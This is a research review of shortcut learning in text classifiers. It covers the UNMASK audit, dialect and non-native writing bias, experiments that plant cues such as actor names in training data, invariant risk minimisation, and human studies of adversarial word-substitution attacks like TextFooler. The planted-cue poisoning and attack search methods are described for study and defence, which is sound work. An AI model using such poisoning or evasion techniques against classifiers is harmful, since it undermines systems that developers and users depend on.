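Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava designed *UNMASK* (August 2026) to automate the whole audit, from finding the correlations in a dataset to testing whether a classifier depends on them.

They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, batches of MNLI examples without the labels and asked it to find surface patterns and write each one as a one-line program that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. One program checks whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not", "never" or a similar word. Running the programs gives an exact count of how often each pattern occurs with each label. From a sample of 5,000 examples, GPT-4o produced 625 candidates, and 172 remained after duplicates and faulty programs were removed.

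Ravuru and Srivastava measured each correlation with an *odds ratio*, which divides the odds of a label when the pattern is present by the odds when it is absent. For example, 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis are contradictions, so the odds are 53 to 47, or 1.13. About 28% of the other pairs are contradictions, so their odds are about 0.39. Dividing the unrounded figures gives an odds ratio of 2.86. A ratio of 1 would mean the pattern carries no information about the label.

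A pattern qualified only if it had a statistically significant odds ratio of at least 1.5 in 70% of the sample and again in the other 30%, a second check that guards against flukes. Ravuru and Srivastava then kept the ten patterns that ranked highest on a combination of odds ratio, how much of the label's data the pattern covered, and how often it predicted the label correctly.

They then tested BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label. The program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the label of the new version without being told what it should be. The pattern counted as exploited if its removal lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant. Five of the ten patterns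 give an idea of the results:

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Share of the label's examples with the pattern | Average fall for BERT (points) | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in both sentences | entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | 15.0 | both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | 7.9 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | 11.1 | both |
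| A word like "all" in one sentence and a word like "never" in the other | contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | 10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | 7.4 | neither |

BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. The three that only BERT exploited all involve contradiction. Both models had trained on the same data, so the correlations in the data can't explain why they differ. Ranking the patterns by odds ratio alone would put the last one in the table first, even though neither model passed the test for using it.

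That last result is less clear than it sounds, because only 27 distinct examples with the pattern yielded usable edits. The average fall for BERT was 7.4 points, nearly as large as for ordinary negation, but with so few examples it wasn't statistically significant. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that size. They think the models probably don't use the pattern, but it would be safer to call the result inconclusive.

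The positive results are also hard to attribute to single patterns, because GPT-4o tried to remove every pattern in an example at once. In one edit it removed four, including ordinary negation and the pattern with the odds ratio of 10.01. The measured fall is therefore an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes, and the nine patterns shouldn't be counted as nine separate shortcuts. Three of the ten are just different measures of word overlap.

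The edits may also make the question harder. Removing the shared words from an entailment forces the model to recognise synonyms or paraphrases, so its confidence might fall even if it never used a crude overlap rule. And some edits may change the correct label. A graduate-level reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that 45 clearly kept the label and five were borderline, for example because "never" had become "rarely". In the worst case, if a tenth of the edits changed the label and the model's probability fell by 80 points on each, those edits alone would produce an average fall of eight points. The real distortion is probably much smaller, but some of the measured effects are themselves about eight points.

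### Why no sentiment words counted as exploited

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the audit on BERT classifiers for two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2. The patterns they found had average odds ratios of about 5, higher than most of the NLI patterns. They could test eight patterns on IMDB and five on SST-2, and none counted as exploited. Removing them changed the classifier's probability by less than one point on average.

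BERT probably doesn't ignore these words, which include "excellent", "superb", "terrible" and "worst" and are genuine reasons for the label. The edit has to keep the review positive after removing "excellent", so the rest of the text must still express approval, and BERT still classifies the review as positive. The test measures whether a classifier needs a particular word when the rest of the text supports the same label, and BERT doesn't need genuine sentiment words in that case. If a classifier relied on a director's name, removing the name from a favourable review should lower the predicted probability of a positive label, even though the praise is still there.

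The result therefore doesn't show that sentiment classifiers avoid shortcuts. The ten patterns on each dataset all consisted of sentiment vocabulary, and none was like "Spielberg". The result also comes from a single training run on each dataset.

### Toxicity and preference data

The toxicity audit used CivilComments, a large collection of online comments that people labelled as toxic or not. Six of the ten patterns contained words for a religion, a race or a sexual orientation. Another covered terms such as "racism" and "sexism", and the rest were insults, interjections and frequent use of "you". BERT and RoBERTa relied on all ten. When GPT-4o removed the patterns from a comment, the predicted probability of "toxic" fell by 24 to 67 percentage points.

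These numbers also come from edits that could remove several patterns together, so the fall of 48.5 points for racial and ethnic terms in BERT may partly reflect the removal of insults from the same comments. In a stricter test that removed only one pattern at a time, nine of the ten patterns still affected BERT's predictions. The largest fall was for insults such as "idiot", which many readers would consider a good reason to call a comment toxic, so people still have to decide whether a pattern found by this method is spurious.

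Ravuru and Srivastava applied only the first half of the method to RewardBench 2, a dataset for testing reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers, often so that developers can train the language model to produce higher-scoring ones. Each item in the dataset has a preferred answer and a rejected one. In one part of the dataset, answers of more than 300 words were much more likely to be rejected, with an odds ratio of 6.39. In the mathematics part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7 for the preferred answer. The highest odds ratio was 161, for refusals of requests for personal information. Refusing may well be the right response to such a request, so that correlation need not be spurious. In the part that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. The audit didn't test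 any reward models, so it can't show that any of them uses these patterns.

### Using the patterns to reduce reliance on shortcuts

The same programs can group training examples by label and by whether a pattern is present. Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups to retrain the classifiers. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, a classifier's accuracy on the group it handles worst. The 16 groups for CivilComments were the toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight identities.

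BERT's worst-group accuracy was initially 59.0%. Retraining only its final layer on equal numbers of examples from each of the groups that the programs had produced raised this to 71.8%. Earlier work had reached 70.1% with the same technique and groups that people had labelled by hand. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. It had started below BERT, so being better at resisting the word-overlap rule did not make it better at handling comments about minorities.

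This technique did not work for NLI, where it lowered BERT's score on MNLI by 3.4 points without a comparable gain elsewhere. Another technique, product of experts, did better. During training, it pairs the classifier with a simple model that uses only the shortcut patterns, so training pushes the classifier less towards learning what those patterns already predict. The best version raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT was still 11 points below the 76% that McCoy and colleagues found for crowd workers.

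Ravuru and Srivastava used product of experts on CivilComments, both with their own patterns and with those from simpler ways of finding shortcuts, such as listing the words most associated with toxicity. For each of the eight identities, the classifier trained with their own patterns wrongly flagged fewer non-toxic comments than the average of the simpler methods but missed more toxic ones. Weakening the link between an identity and toxicity can shift mistakes from one kind to the other, and someone has to decide which kind matters more.

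The method can find only patterns that fit into a short program. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning. They tested two small classifiers from several years ago because earlier research had already established many of these models' shortcuts. This makes the models useful for checking the method, but the results provide little evidence of how newer models behave.

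### Classifiers in use: dialect and non-native writing

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined datasets used to train filters for abusive posts. Features of African American English correlated with the "offensive" labels, and classifiers trained on the data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive as they were other tweets. The bias began with the human labels. Annotators became significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably written in. An audit that treats the existing labels as correct would miss part of the problem, because the classifier and the annotators make the same mistake.

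None of the ten toxicity patterns in *UNMASK* concerns dialect. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of dialect more directly. It gave language models texts with the same meaning in African American English and standard American English, so differences in content couldn't explain the results. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials.

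Detectors of AI-written text can be biased in a similar way. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors classified 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they correctly classified nearly all of a set of essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors flag text in which each word is easy to predict from the ones before it. Language models tend to write like that, but so do people with a limited vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged as AI-written fell to about 12%.

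Detectors can avoid this bias. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) built detectors with essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. However, the researchers trained and tested them on the same kind of essay, which is much easier than what a teacher does when running a general-purpose detector on whatever a student hands in.

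## Experiments that plant or remove a correlation in the training data

UNMASK's edits often removed several patterns from a text at once, which makes it hard to say how much any one of them mattered. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling the training data. They take an ordinary dataset, add an irrelevant feature to some of the examples with one label, and train a classifier on the result. Then they add the feature to test texts with the other label. If the classifier makes more mistakes on these than on the same texts without the feature, the planted correlation is the likely cause. They can also vary how often the feature appears and how consistently it matches the label, to find how strong a correlation must be before a classifier uses it.

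### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a cue much like the director's name in the "Spielberg failure" example. They cut film reviews down to extracts of about two sentences and used software to find the actors' names. In a small share of the 24,862 training extracts, they replaced the name with one of two chosen actors, one appearing only in favourable reviews and the other only in unfavourable ones. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to label the sentiment, then tested it on about 10,000 other extracts, changing only the name.

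With planted names in 0.3% of the training data, or roughly 75 extracts, GPT-2's accuracy was as follows.

| True sentiment | Original name | Planted name that fits the sentiment | Planted name that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Unfavourable | 69.9% | 87.4% | 33.4% |

Accuracy fell by 33 points on average when the actor's name contradicted the review's sentiment. GPT-2 classified two thirds of the unfavourable reviews as favourable when they mentioned the "good" actor, which is much worse than guessing. When 1% of the training data contained planted names, it misclassified every review whose sentiment contradicted the name. Planting names in 0.1% of the data, about 25 extracts, still had a clear effect.

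At the 0.1% rate, accuracy still fell by four points when only 80% of an actor's appearances matched the label, which means about 20 extracts with one label and five with the other. Gardner and colleagues' single-word test would give that name a $z$ of 3, well below the threshold of about 5 that they used for SNLI. So a correlation too weak for a word-by-word audit to flag can still affect a classifier, though four points is a small effect.

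The classifier probably relied more on the names because the extracts were short. Two sentences often contain little evidence of what the reviewer thought, and GPT-2 was only 77% accurate on the original versions. A whole review would give a classifier more evidence.

Eshuijs and colleagues also looked for the parts of GPT-2 responsible for the effect. The model keeps a list of numbers for each word (or piece of a word) and updates it layer by layer. Components called attention heads copy information from one word's list to another's, and MLP layers transform each list separately. The researchers ran the model on a review with a planted name and on the same review with a neutral name. They copied internal values from one run into the other, one component at a time, to see which copies changed the output.

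The first MLP layer picked up information specific to the name, and a few attention heads in the late layers copied it to the position where the model produces its label. Transferring only this pathway's values from a "bad actor" run into a neutral run reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on favourable reviews. Switching off the heads cut the average accuracy loss caused by a contradictory name from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point.

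Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model determines the label before it has processed the whole review. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the values it stores at the name can't reflect any later word. But the heads add this information at the end of the prompt, when the rest of the review is also available. The evidence fits equally well with a more modest claim, that the name pushes the output towards one label by an amount that doesn't depend on the words after it. A fixed weight on "Spielberg" in a bag-of-words classifier has a similar effect.

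### Sentence structure as a cue

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) planted a link between subject area and sentence structure. This cue is harder to spot than a suspicious name, which an auditor can find by counting words. The researchers took facts from a database derived from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact its own sequence of parts of speech. For example, facts about countries took the form "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]". They trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples and then tested whether the models could supply the missing half of a fact. Although the task is completion rather than classification, the logic of the experiment is the same.

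The table gives accuracy for the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2. In each cell, the first figure is for sentences in the structure the models had learned for that subject, and the second is for sentences in a structure taken from another subject.

| Wording of the test sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
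| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference to accuracy, but using another subject's sentence structure roughly halved it. The largest model was no less affected than the smallest. Shaib and colleagues open with a model that answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but in their controlled test, keeping the structure and filling it with random words mostly led to wrong answers.

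It is also debatable whether the models were wrong to use structure. Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote neutral sentences so that the wording would give no hint of the subject, but this also left unclear which fact to supply. "Paris shares an established relationship with" could end in "France", "Europe" or "the Seine". If structure was the best available clue to the intended fact, a sensible reader trained on the same sentences might have used it too. The results are clear evidence that language models can learn such a link, but weaker evidence that the link overrides meaning, because the sentences contained little meaning that could conflict with it.

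Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same problem in models they had not altered, using sentiment and NLI questions. They tried several prompt templates for each item and treated a template as in-domain if the model answered correctly with it, and as out-of-domain if not. When they replaced words in the templates with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on sentiment with the in-domain templates and 48% with the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both.

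This sorting makes a gap likely for any model that is sensitive to phrasing, whatever the reason, because a template that worked or failed before a synonym swap will tend to do the same after it. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative, since they could not confirm that either model was trained on the dataset the templates came from. They did not test reasoning models, and the models they tested are no longer recent.

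### Cues in later training and in prompts

Developers usually train a language model further after its initial training to make its answers more useful. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted patterns in either 10% or 90% of the examples used at this stage. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate good answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches it to favour the better answer in a pair; and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which uses answers individually marked good or bad. The models again wrote answers instead of choosing labels.

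The table shows average accuracy for three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, first with the pattern in 10% of the data and then with it in 90%.

| Pattern in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: contain an irrelevant common word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: always a number from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
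| Questions about a passage: contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions about a passage: found late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions about a passage: always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Irrelevant words and dates hardly reduced accuracy, but the models may still have learned them. A model that had learned to put a date in every answer could still answer correctly, so its accuracy would not reveal the habit. In classification, a planted cue can contradict the correct label, and a model that follows it then gets the answer wrong. Accuracy fell most when the good answer in the training data was nearly always "no answer", which is closer to teaching the wrong behaviour directly than to planting a spurious correlation.

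Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are more robust in maths and that SFT is better for questions about a passage. But those differences were already present when the spurious pattern was at 10%, and the study did not compare this with 0%. SFT also used a learning rate four to seven times that of the other two methods, so it may simply have changed the models more. The safest conclusion is that a ninefold increase in a spurious pattern does not necessarily lower accuracy, and that the kind of pattern matters a great deal.

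A model can even pick up a cue from its prompt, without further training. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave language models a prompt with four labelled examples and added a meaningless word or sentence to those with one label. They then added the same cue to test texts with a different label. OPT-13B, the largest model they tried, scored 96.0% on film-review sentiment normally, 75.4% with a planted word and 62.3% with the sentence "This is a shortcut". With eight examples, the cue worked even if only one contained it. An archaic writing style also worked as a cue.

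These models are long obsolete, and the best-known claim from the work, that larger models are more vulnerable, was doubtful even then. It held fairly well for classification, but on a task that involved picking out film directors' names, a planted word lowered the smallest OPT model's score by 15.6 points and the largest model's by only 6.6.

### Rewriting examples to break a correlation

Removing a correlation from the training data should prevent a classifier from learning it as a shortcut. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to edit film reviews and NLI examples just enough to change the correct label. For example, a favourable review of a horror film became an unfavourable one. In the combined data, everything the workers left alone, such as the genre and the actors' names, occurs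 equally often with each label. Classifiers trained only on the original texts did badly on the edited ones, and vice versa, but classifiers trained on both sets did well on both.

The benefit often disappears on data from other sources. Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, identified two causes. First, workers change words that are good evidence for the label but usually leave other good evidence alone, and the paired data can discourage a model from learning to use what they leave. For example, if every worker turned "great" into "terrible", a classifier could do very well on the pairs without learning anything about sarcasm. Second, the edits can strengthen a spurious correlation. When workers produce contradictions by adding "not", they make negation an even better predictor of "contradiction". Both problems come from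 a lack of variety in the edits, so more edits of the same kind won't solve them.

### Penalising unstable correlations

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) leaves the texts as they are and changes the training objective. It doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut, as the retraining in the UNMASK audit did. It does require training data from at least two sources, or *environments*, in which the shortcut's reliability differs. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tests the usual practical version, which minimises

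$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^{e}(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R^{e}(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^{2}_{w=1}\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the score that the classifier gives a text, $R^{e}$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. The second term penalizes the classifier if scaling all its scores slightly up or down would lower the loss in that environment, which means it is too cautious or too confident there. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

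Suppose an irrelevant word agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. Ordinary training pools the two and gives the matching label a probability of 80%. Using the word this way lowers the summed loss from 1.39 to 1.00, so the model learns to rely on it. But 80% is too low for the first environment and too high for the second. With $\lambda=100$, IRM's penalty for this mismatch is about 3.8, far more than the 0.39 reduction in loss, so IRM gives the word almost no weight. A word that agreed with the label 80% of the time in both environments would incur no penalty.

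The researchers planted cues in each of three datasets in three ways. One way was to insert "moon" or "sun" throughout book reviews, depending on whether readers had found the review helpful. In the test data, the researchers reversed the correlation. Accuracy on the book reviews was 11.7% with ordinary training and 67.2% with invariant risk minimization (IRM). Across all nine combinations of dataset and type of cue, IRM was 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate than ordinary training when the correlation was reversed, and 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate when it wasn't.

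IRM did less well with the actor names from *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. The researchers planted Morgan Freeman's name in favourable reviews and Adam Sandler's in unfavourable ones. They followed this pairing every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The planted names appeared in 5% of the reviews.

| Test reviews | Ordinary training | IRM, $\lambda=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| No planted name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
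| Name fits the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but also less accurate on reviews without them. A weaker penalty ($\lambda=10$) avoided the loss of overall accuracy but left most of the sensitivity. Under the strong penalty, Morgan Freeman's name still lowered accuracy on unfavourable reviews by 14.8 points, but the penalty overcorrected for Adam Sandler, whose name raised accuracy on favourable reviews by 5.1 points. Averaging the two effects understates how sensitive the classifier was to the names.

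A likely reason is that "moon" has no connection with sentiment, whereas a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about both actors. The associations with their names may differ in strength and may overlap with useful information about films. A single penalty then suppresses one name too little and the other too much. The researchers suggest the first part of this explanation but did not test it.

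IRM's good results also depended on favourable conditions. The researchers built environments in which the cue's reliability was certain to differ. Without that difference, IRM reduces to ordinary training. They note that earlier work with natural groupings, such as the genres in MNLI, found only limited benefits. They also chose $\lambda$ for the main experiments using accuracy after the cue reversed, which a developer who didn't know about the cue could not do. Other values gave similar results, however. Finally, they trained only the final layer of a small language model, which may also be why ordinary training relied on the actors less heavily here than in the original experiment, where names in 1% of the data were enough to decide every label.

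### From planted cues to natural ones

Planting a cue can show that a certain level of correlation is enough to create a shortcut, but not how often real data contains that much. Several of these experiments also weakened the legitimate evidence, which makes a model more likely to rely on a shortcut. The actor-name experiment used very short extracts, and the IRM study deliberately mislabeled some training examples.

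The same kind of correlation can dominate a hard task but matter much less in an easier one, where the legitimate evidence is stronger. The IRM study showed this with real biographies, where the task was to identify a person's profession and the natural cue was gender. The researchers exaggerated the correlation in training, mislabelled a quarter of the training examples and then reversed the correlation in the test. Ordinary training averaged 28.3% accuracy on pairs of similar professions, such as physician and nurse, but 58.4% on dissimilar pairs, such as rapper and nurse. In a supplementary test with six professions, run only once, it reached 70.6%, and only about a quarter of the answers followed the gender cue.

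Models can be sensitive to gender even when nobody has planted a correlation in their training data. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital records showed each of 16 diseases, and changed a single word that gave the patient's gender. They chose diseases for which they considered gender irrelevant to the diagnosis. Depending on the disease, between 9.7% and 53.5% of the answers changed. They reduced the highest figure, for hypertension, to 38.0% by adjusting the model's output according to how its preference between "yes" and "no" developed across the layers. The task is realistic, but the sensitivity can't be traced to a particular correlation in the training data from these results. Because more than half the answers changed for hypertension, some of the effect may also be general instability in a small model that was close to undecided.

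Experiments on models don't show whether people would avoid a planted cue if they learned from the same examples. Tang and colleagues state in a caption that human participants ignore such cues, but they describe no experiment with people. People who sort film reviews already know what a favourable review is and don't need to learn it from the labels, so ignoring an actor's name would be fairly easy for them. Irrelevant cues can still affect people, as they did the annotators who judged tweets differently after learning the dialect they were written in. A fairer comparison would teach people an unfamiliar labelling task from examples alone, with a cue planted in some of them, and then test them on examples where the cue points to the wrong label.

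## Edits chosen to fool a model, judged by human readers

Researchers can search for a rewording that changes a trained classifier's answer, without planting a cue or knowing anything about the training data. They call the rewording an *adversarial example* and the search procedure an *attack*. Papers that introduce an attack usually claim that its edits fool the classifier and that a human reader would see no real change. Anyone can check the first claim by running the classifier, but the second is an assumption about people, and later studies found that it is often wrong.

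### How the search works

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the best-known attack of this kind. It needs access only to the classifier's outputs. It ranks the words in a text by how much each one affects the classifier's decision, then replaces them with near-synonyms one at a time, starting with the most important, until the label changes.

A similarity limit is supposed to keep the meaning intact. The software represents each word as a list of numbers, which an earlier training step has adjusted so that synonyms get similar lists and antonyms get different ones. It then compares two words $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between their lists:

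$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

TextFooler accepts a replacement that scores at least 0.5, where the maximum is 1, and has the same part of speech as the original word. It applies a similar test to the whole text.

A search like this measures a worst case. If each permitted rewording of a review had an independent 1% chance of changing the classifier's answer, a search through 100 of them would succeed 63% of the time. A 90% success rate therefore means that the attack found a harmful edit for 90% of the texts, not that the classifier fails on 90% of rewordings. The comparison with people is also uneven, because readers see only the edits that fooled the classifier, and nobody chose those edits for their effect on readers.

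### The early claims

In an early attack on question-answering systems, Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to each passage. Crowd workers checked the candidate sentences and removed any that were ungrammatical or conflicted with the correct answer. The attack then tried up to five of the remaining sentences and kept the one that lowered the system's score the most. Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

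People's scores fell too, from 92.6% to 79.5%. Jia and Liang attribute much of this drop to the worst-case rule, since people who answer five versions of a question will sometimes slip on one for unrelated reasons. When they added one randomly chosen sentence instead, people scored 89.2% and the systems' average rose to 46.6%. The systems still lost about 25 points more than people did, compared with 26 under the worst-case rule, so picking the worst sentence doesn't explain the gap, at least for these systems.

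Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for paraphrases instead, which they generated by translating sentences into Portuguese or French and back. They turned the paraphrases that changed a model's answer into find-and-replace rules. With a film-review classifier, replacing "movie" with "film" changed 2% of the correct answers, replacing "film" with "movie" changed 1%, and replacing "is" with "was" changed 4%. These rates are low because each rule makes the same replacement in every text, even though the rules came from a search for harmful ones.

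Ribeiro and colleagues also tested how often crowd workers and the automatic method could find a paraphrase that fooled the classifier but kept the sentence's meaning. The workers had ten tries per sentence and could see whether each try changed the classifier's answer. They succeeded on 25% of the sentences. The automatic method succeeded on 26%, or 33% when people filtered its suggestions. For more than half of the sentences, neither the workers nor the method succeeded.

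Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran TextFooler against BERT on five datasets in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, and TextFooler changed 85% to 95% of BERT's answers. There was much less evidence about human readers. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists only two participants in TextFooler's original human evaluation.

### Whether the edits keep the meaning

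Morris and colleagues asked readers whether edits preserved a sentence's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They suspected that asking about similarity, as earlier studies had, was the wrong question, because two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28. Those of an older attack, which uses a genetic algorithm to recombine candidate edits over many rounds, averaged 2.70. One of TextFooler's successful attacks changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's answer changed from positive to negative, but a reader might well have judged the edited version negative too.

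According to a grammar checker, 38% of the edits from the two attacks introduced grammatical errors. Readers could also tell altered sentences from real ones 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum similarity for whole texts at 0.98 and added the grammar checker. They had chosen these minimums so that readers would, on average, agree that the meaning was the same.

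| Dataset | Success, original limits | Success, stricter limits | Readers' rating of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 → 4.06 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 → 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (single sentences) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 → 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not measured |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not measured |

TextFooler had fooled BERT mostly with replacements that weren't really synonyms, rather than with bad grammar. Switching off only the word-similarity limit raised the attack's success rate to between 53% and 87%, while switching off only the grammar checker raised it by less than two points. A more thorough search didn't help much. With all the stricter limits in place, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% of the Rotten Tomatoes sentences, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's own search, although it queried BERT about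 160 times as often.

The stricter figures probably understate how often a valid substitution exists. Cosine similarity is only a rough guide to meaning, so a minimum of 0.9 will exclude some good synonyms along with the bad ones. The test also covers only swaps of one word for another. Morris and colleagues say it remains to be seen how BERT would handle broader paraphrases that keep the meaning.

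### Whether the edits keep the label

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether such edits at least preserve the label by asking 378 people to label original and altered reviews of up to 50 words. Nine attacks on a small version of BERT produced the altered reviews. The researchers also asked whether a computer had altered the text, which words it had changed, whether the grammar was right and whether the meaning was clear.

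Readers labelled 71.9% of the altered texts correctly. Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise the 28% that readers mislabelled, but readers also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points of the error.

How often readers chose the correct label depended heavily on the attack. For BAE and CLARE, they were right only 55% of the time, not much better than guessing. Both attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit the context, but these words can change the meaning, because "terrible" fits in most of the places where "wonderful" does. For TextFooler, readers were right 85.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 88.8% for original texts. The number of words changed made no difference to how often readers were right.

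But the same readers didn't think TextFooler preserved the meaning, giving it an average of 2.47 on a scale from 1 (no) to 4 (yes). This fits what Morris and colleagues found. Most of TextFooler's edits preserve the label but not the meaning, so whether they look valid depends on which of the two a study measures.

### Whether readers notice anything odd

In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers thought a computer had altered 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals. When they suspected a text, they identified only 45% of the changed words.

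Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, found a much smaller difference. They collected 3,715 ratings of film-review sentences on a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the sentence and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Originals averaged 2.05, TextFooler's edits 2.24 and the genetic algorithm's 2.23. Neither difference from the originals was statistically significant, though both came close. BAE's edits averaged 2.68, and those of an attack that adds misspellings averaged 2.55.

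To compare their results with the earlier survey, Tonni and colleagues counted every score above 1 as suspicion. This gave 71% for altered texts, which they consider closer to the earlier 60%. But by the same rule, readers were suspicious of 61% of the originals, compared with 21% in the earlier survey. The gap between altered and original texts is a better comparison, and it was 10 percentage points here and 39 in the earlier survey. Counting only scores of 4 and 5 also gives a gap of 10 points, so the two studies disagree.

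How each study asked the question may explain some of this. Dyrmishi and colleagues told participants that a program had replaced words in some of the texts, and asked them about grammar and clarity before asking whether a computer had altered the text. Tonni and colleagues showed participants long batches of sentences without saying that four fifths were altered. When they told a second group that most of the sentences were altered, ratings went up for originals as well as edits. Individual judgements are also unreliable. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three agreed on only 43.

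A phishing email has to get past both a filter and its recipient, so it matters whether the recipient finds the wording suspicious. Suspicion matters less when comparing how people and classifiers label a text, because a reader can notice that "motorbike" is a strange word for a film and still know what the reviewer thought of the film.

### People choosing the substitutions

If automatic attacks break the rules because they don't understand the text, people might do better. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues asked 43 crowd workers to replace single words in film reviews while preserving the meaning and grammar. The workers saw how each change affected a RoBERTa classifier's output, with the words that mattered most to the classifier highlighted. The researchers then ran four automatic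 attacks on the same 170 reviews and asked other people to rate the sentiment of the results.

The fourth column is the product of the second and third, and is a rough estimate of how often each attacker found an edit that fooled RoBERTa but not the readers.

| Attacker | Changed RoBERTa's answer | Successful edits that kept the sentiment | Both | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
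| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
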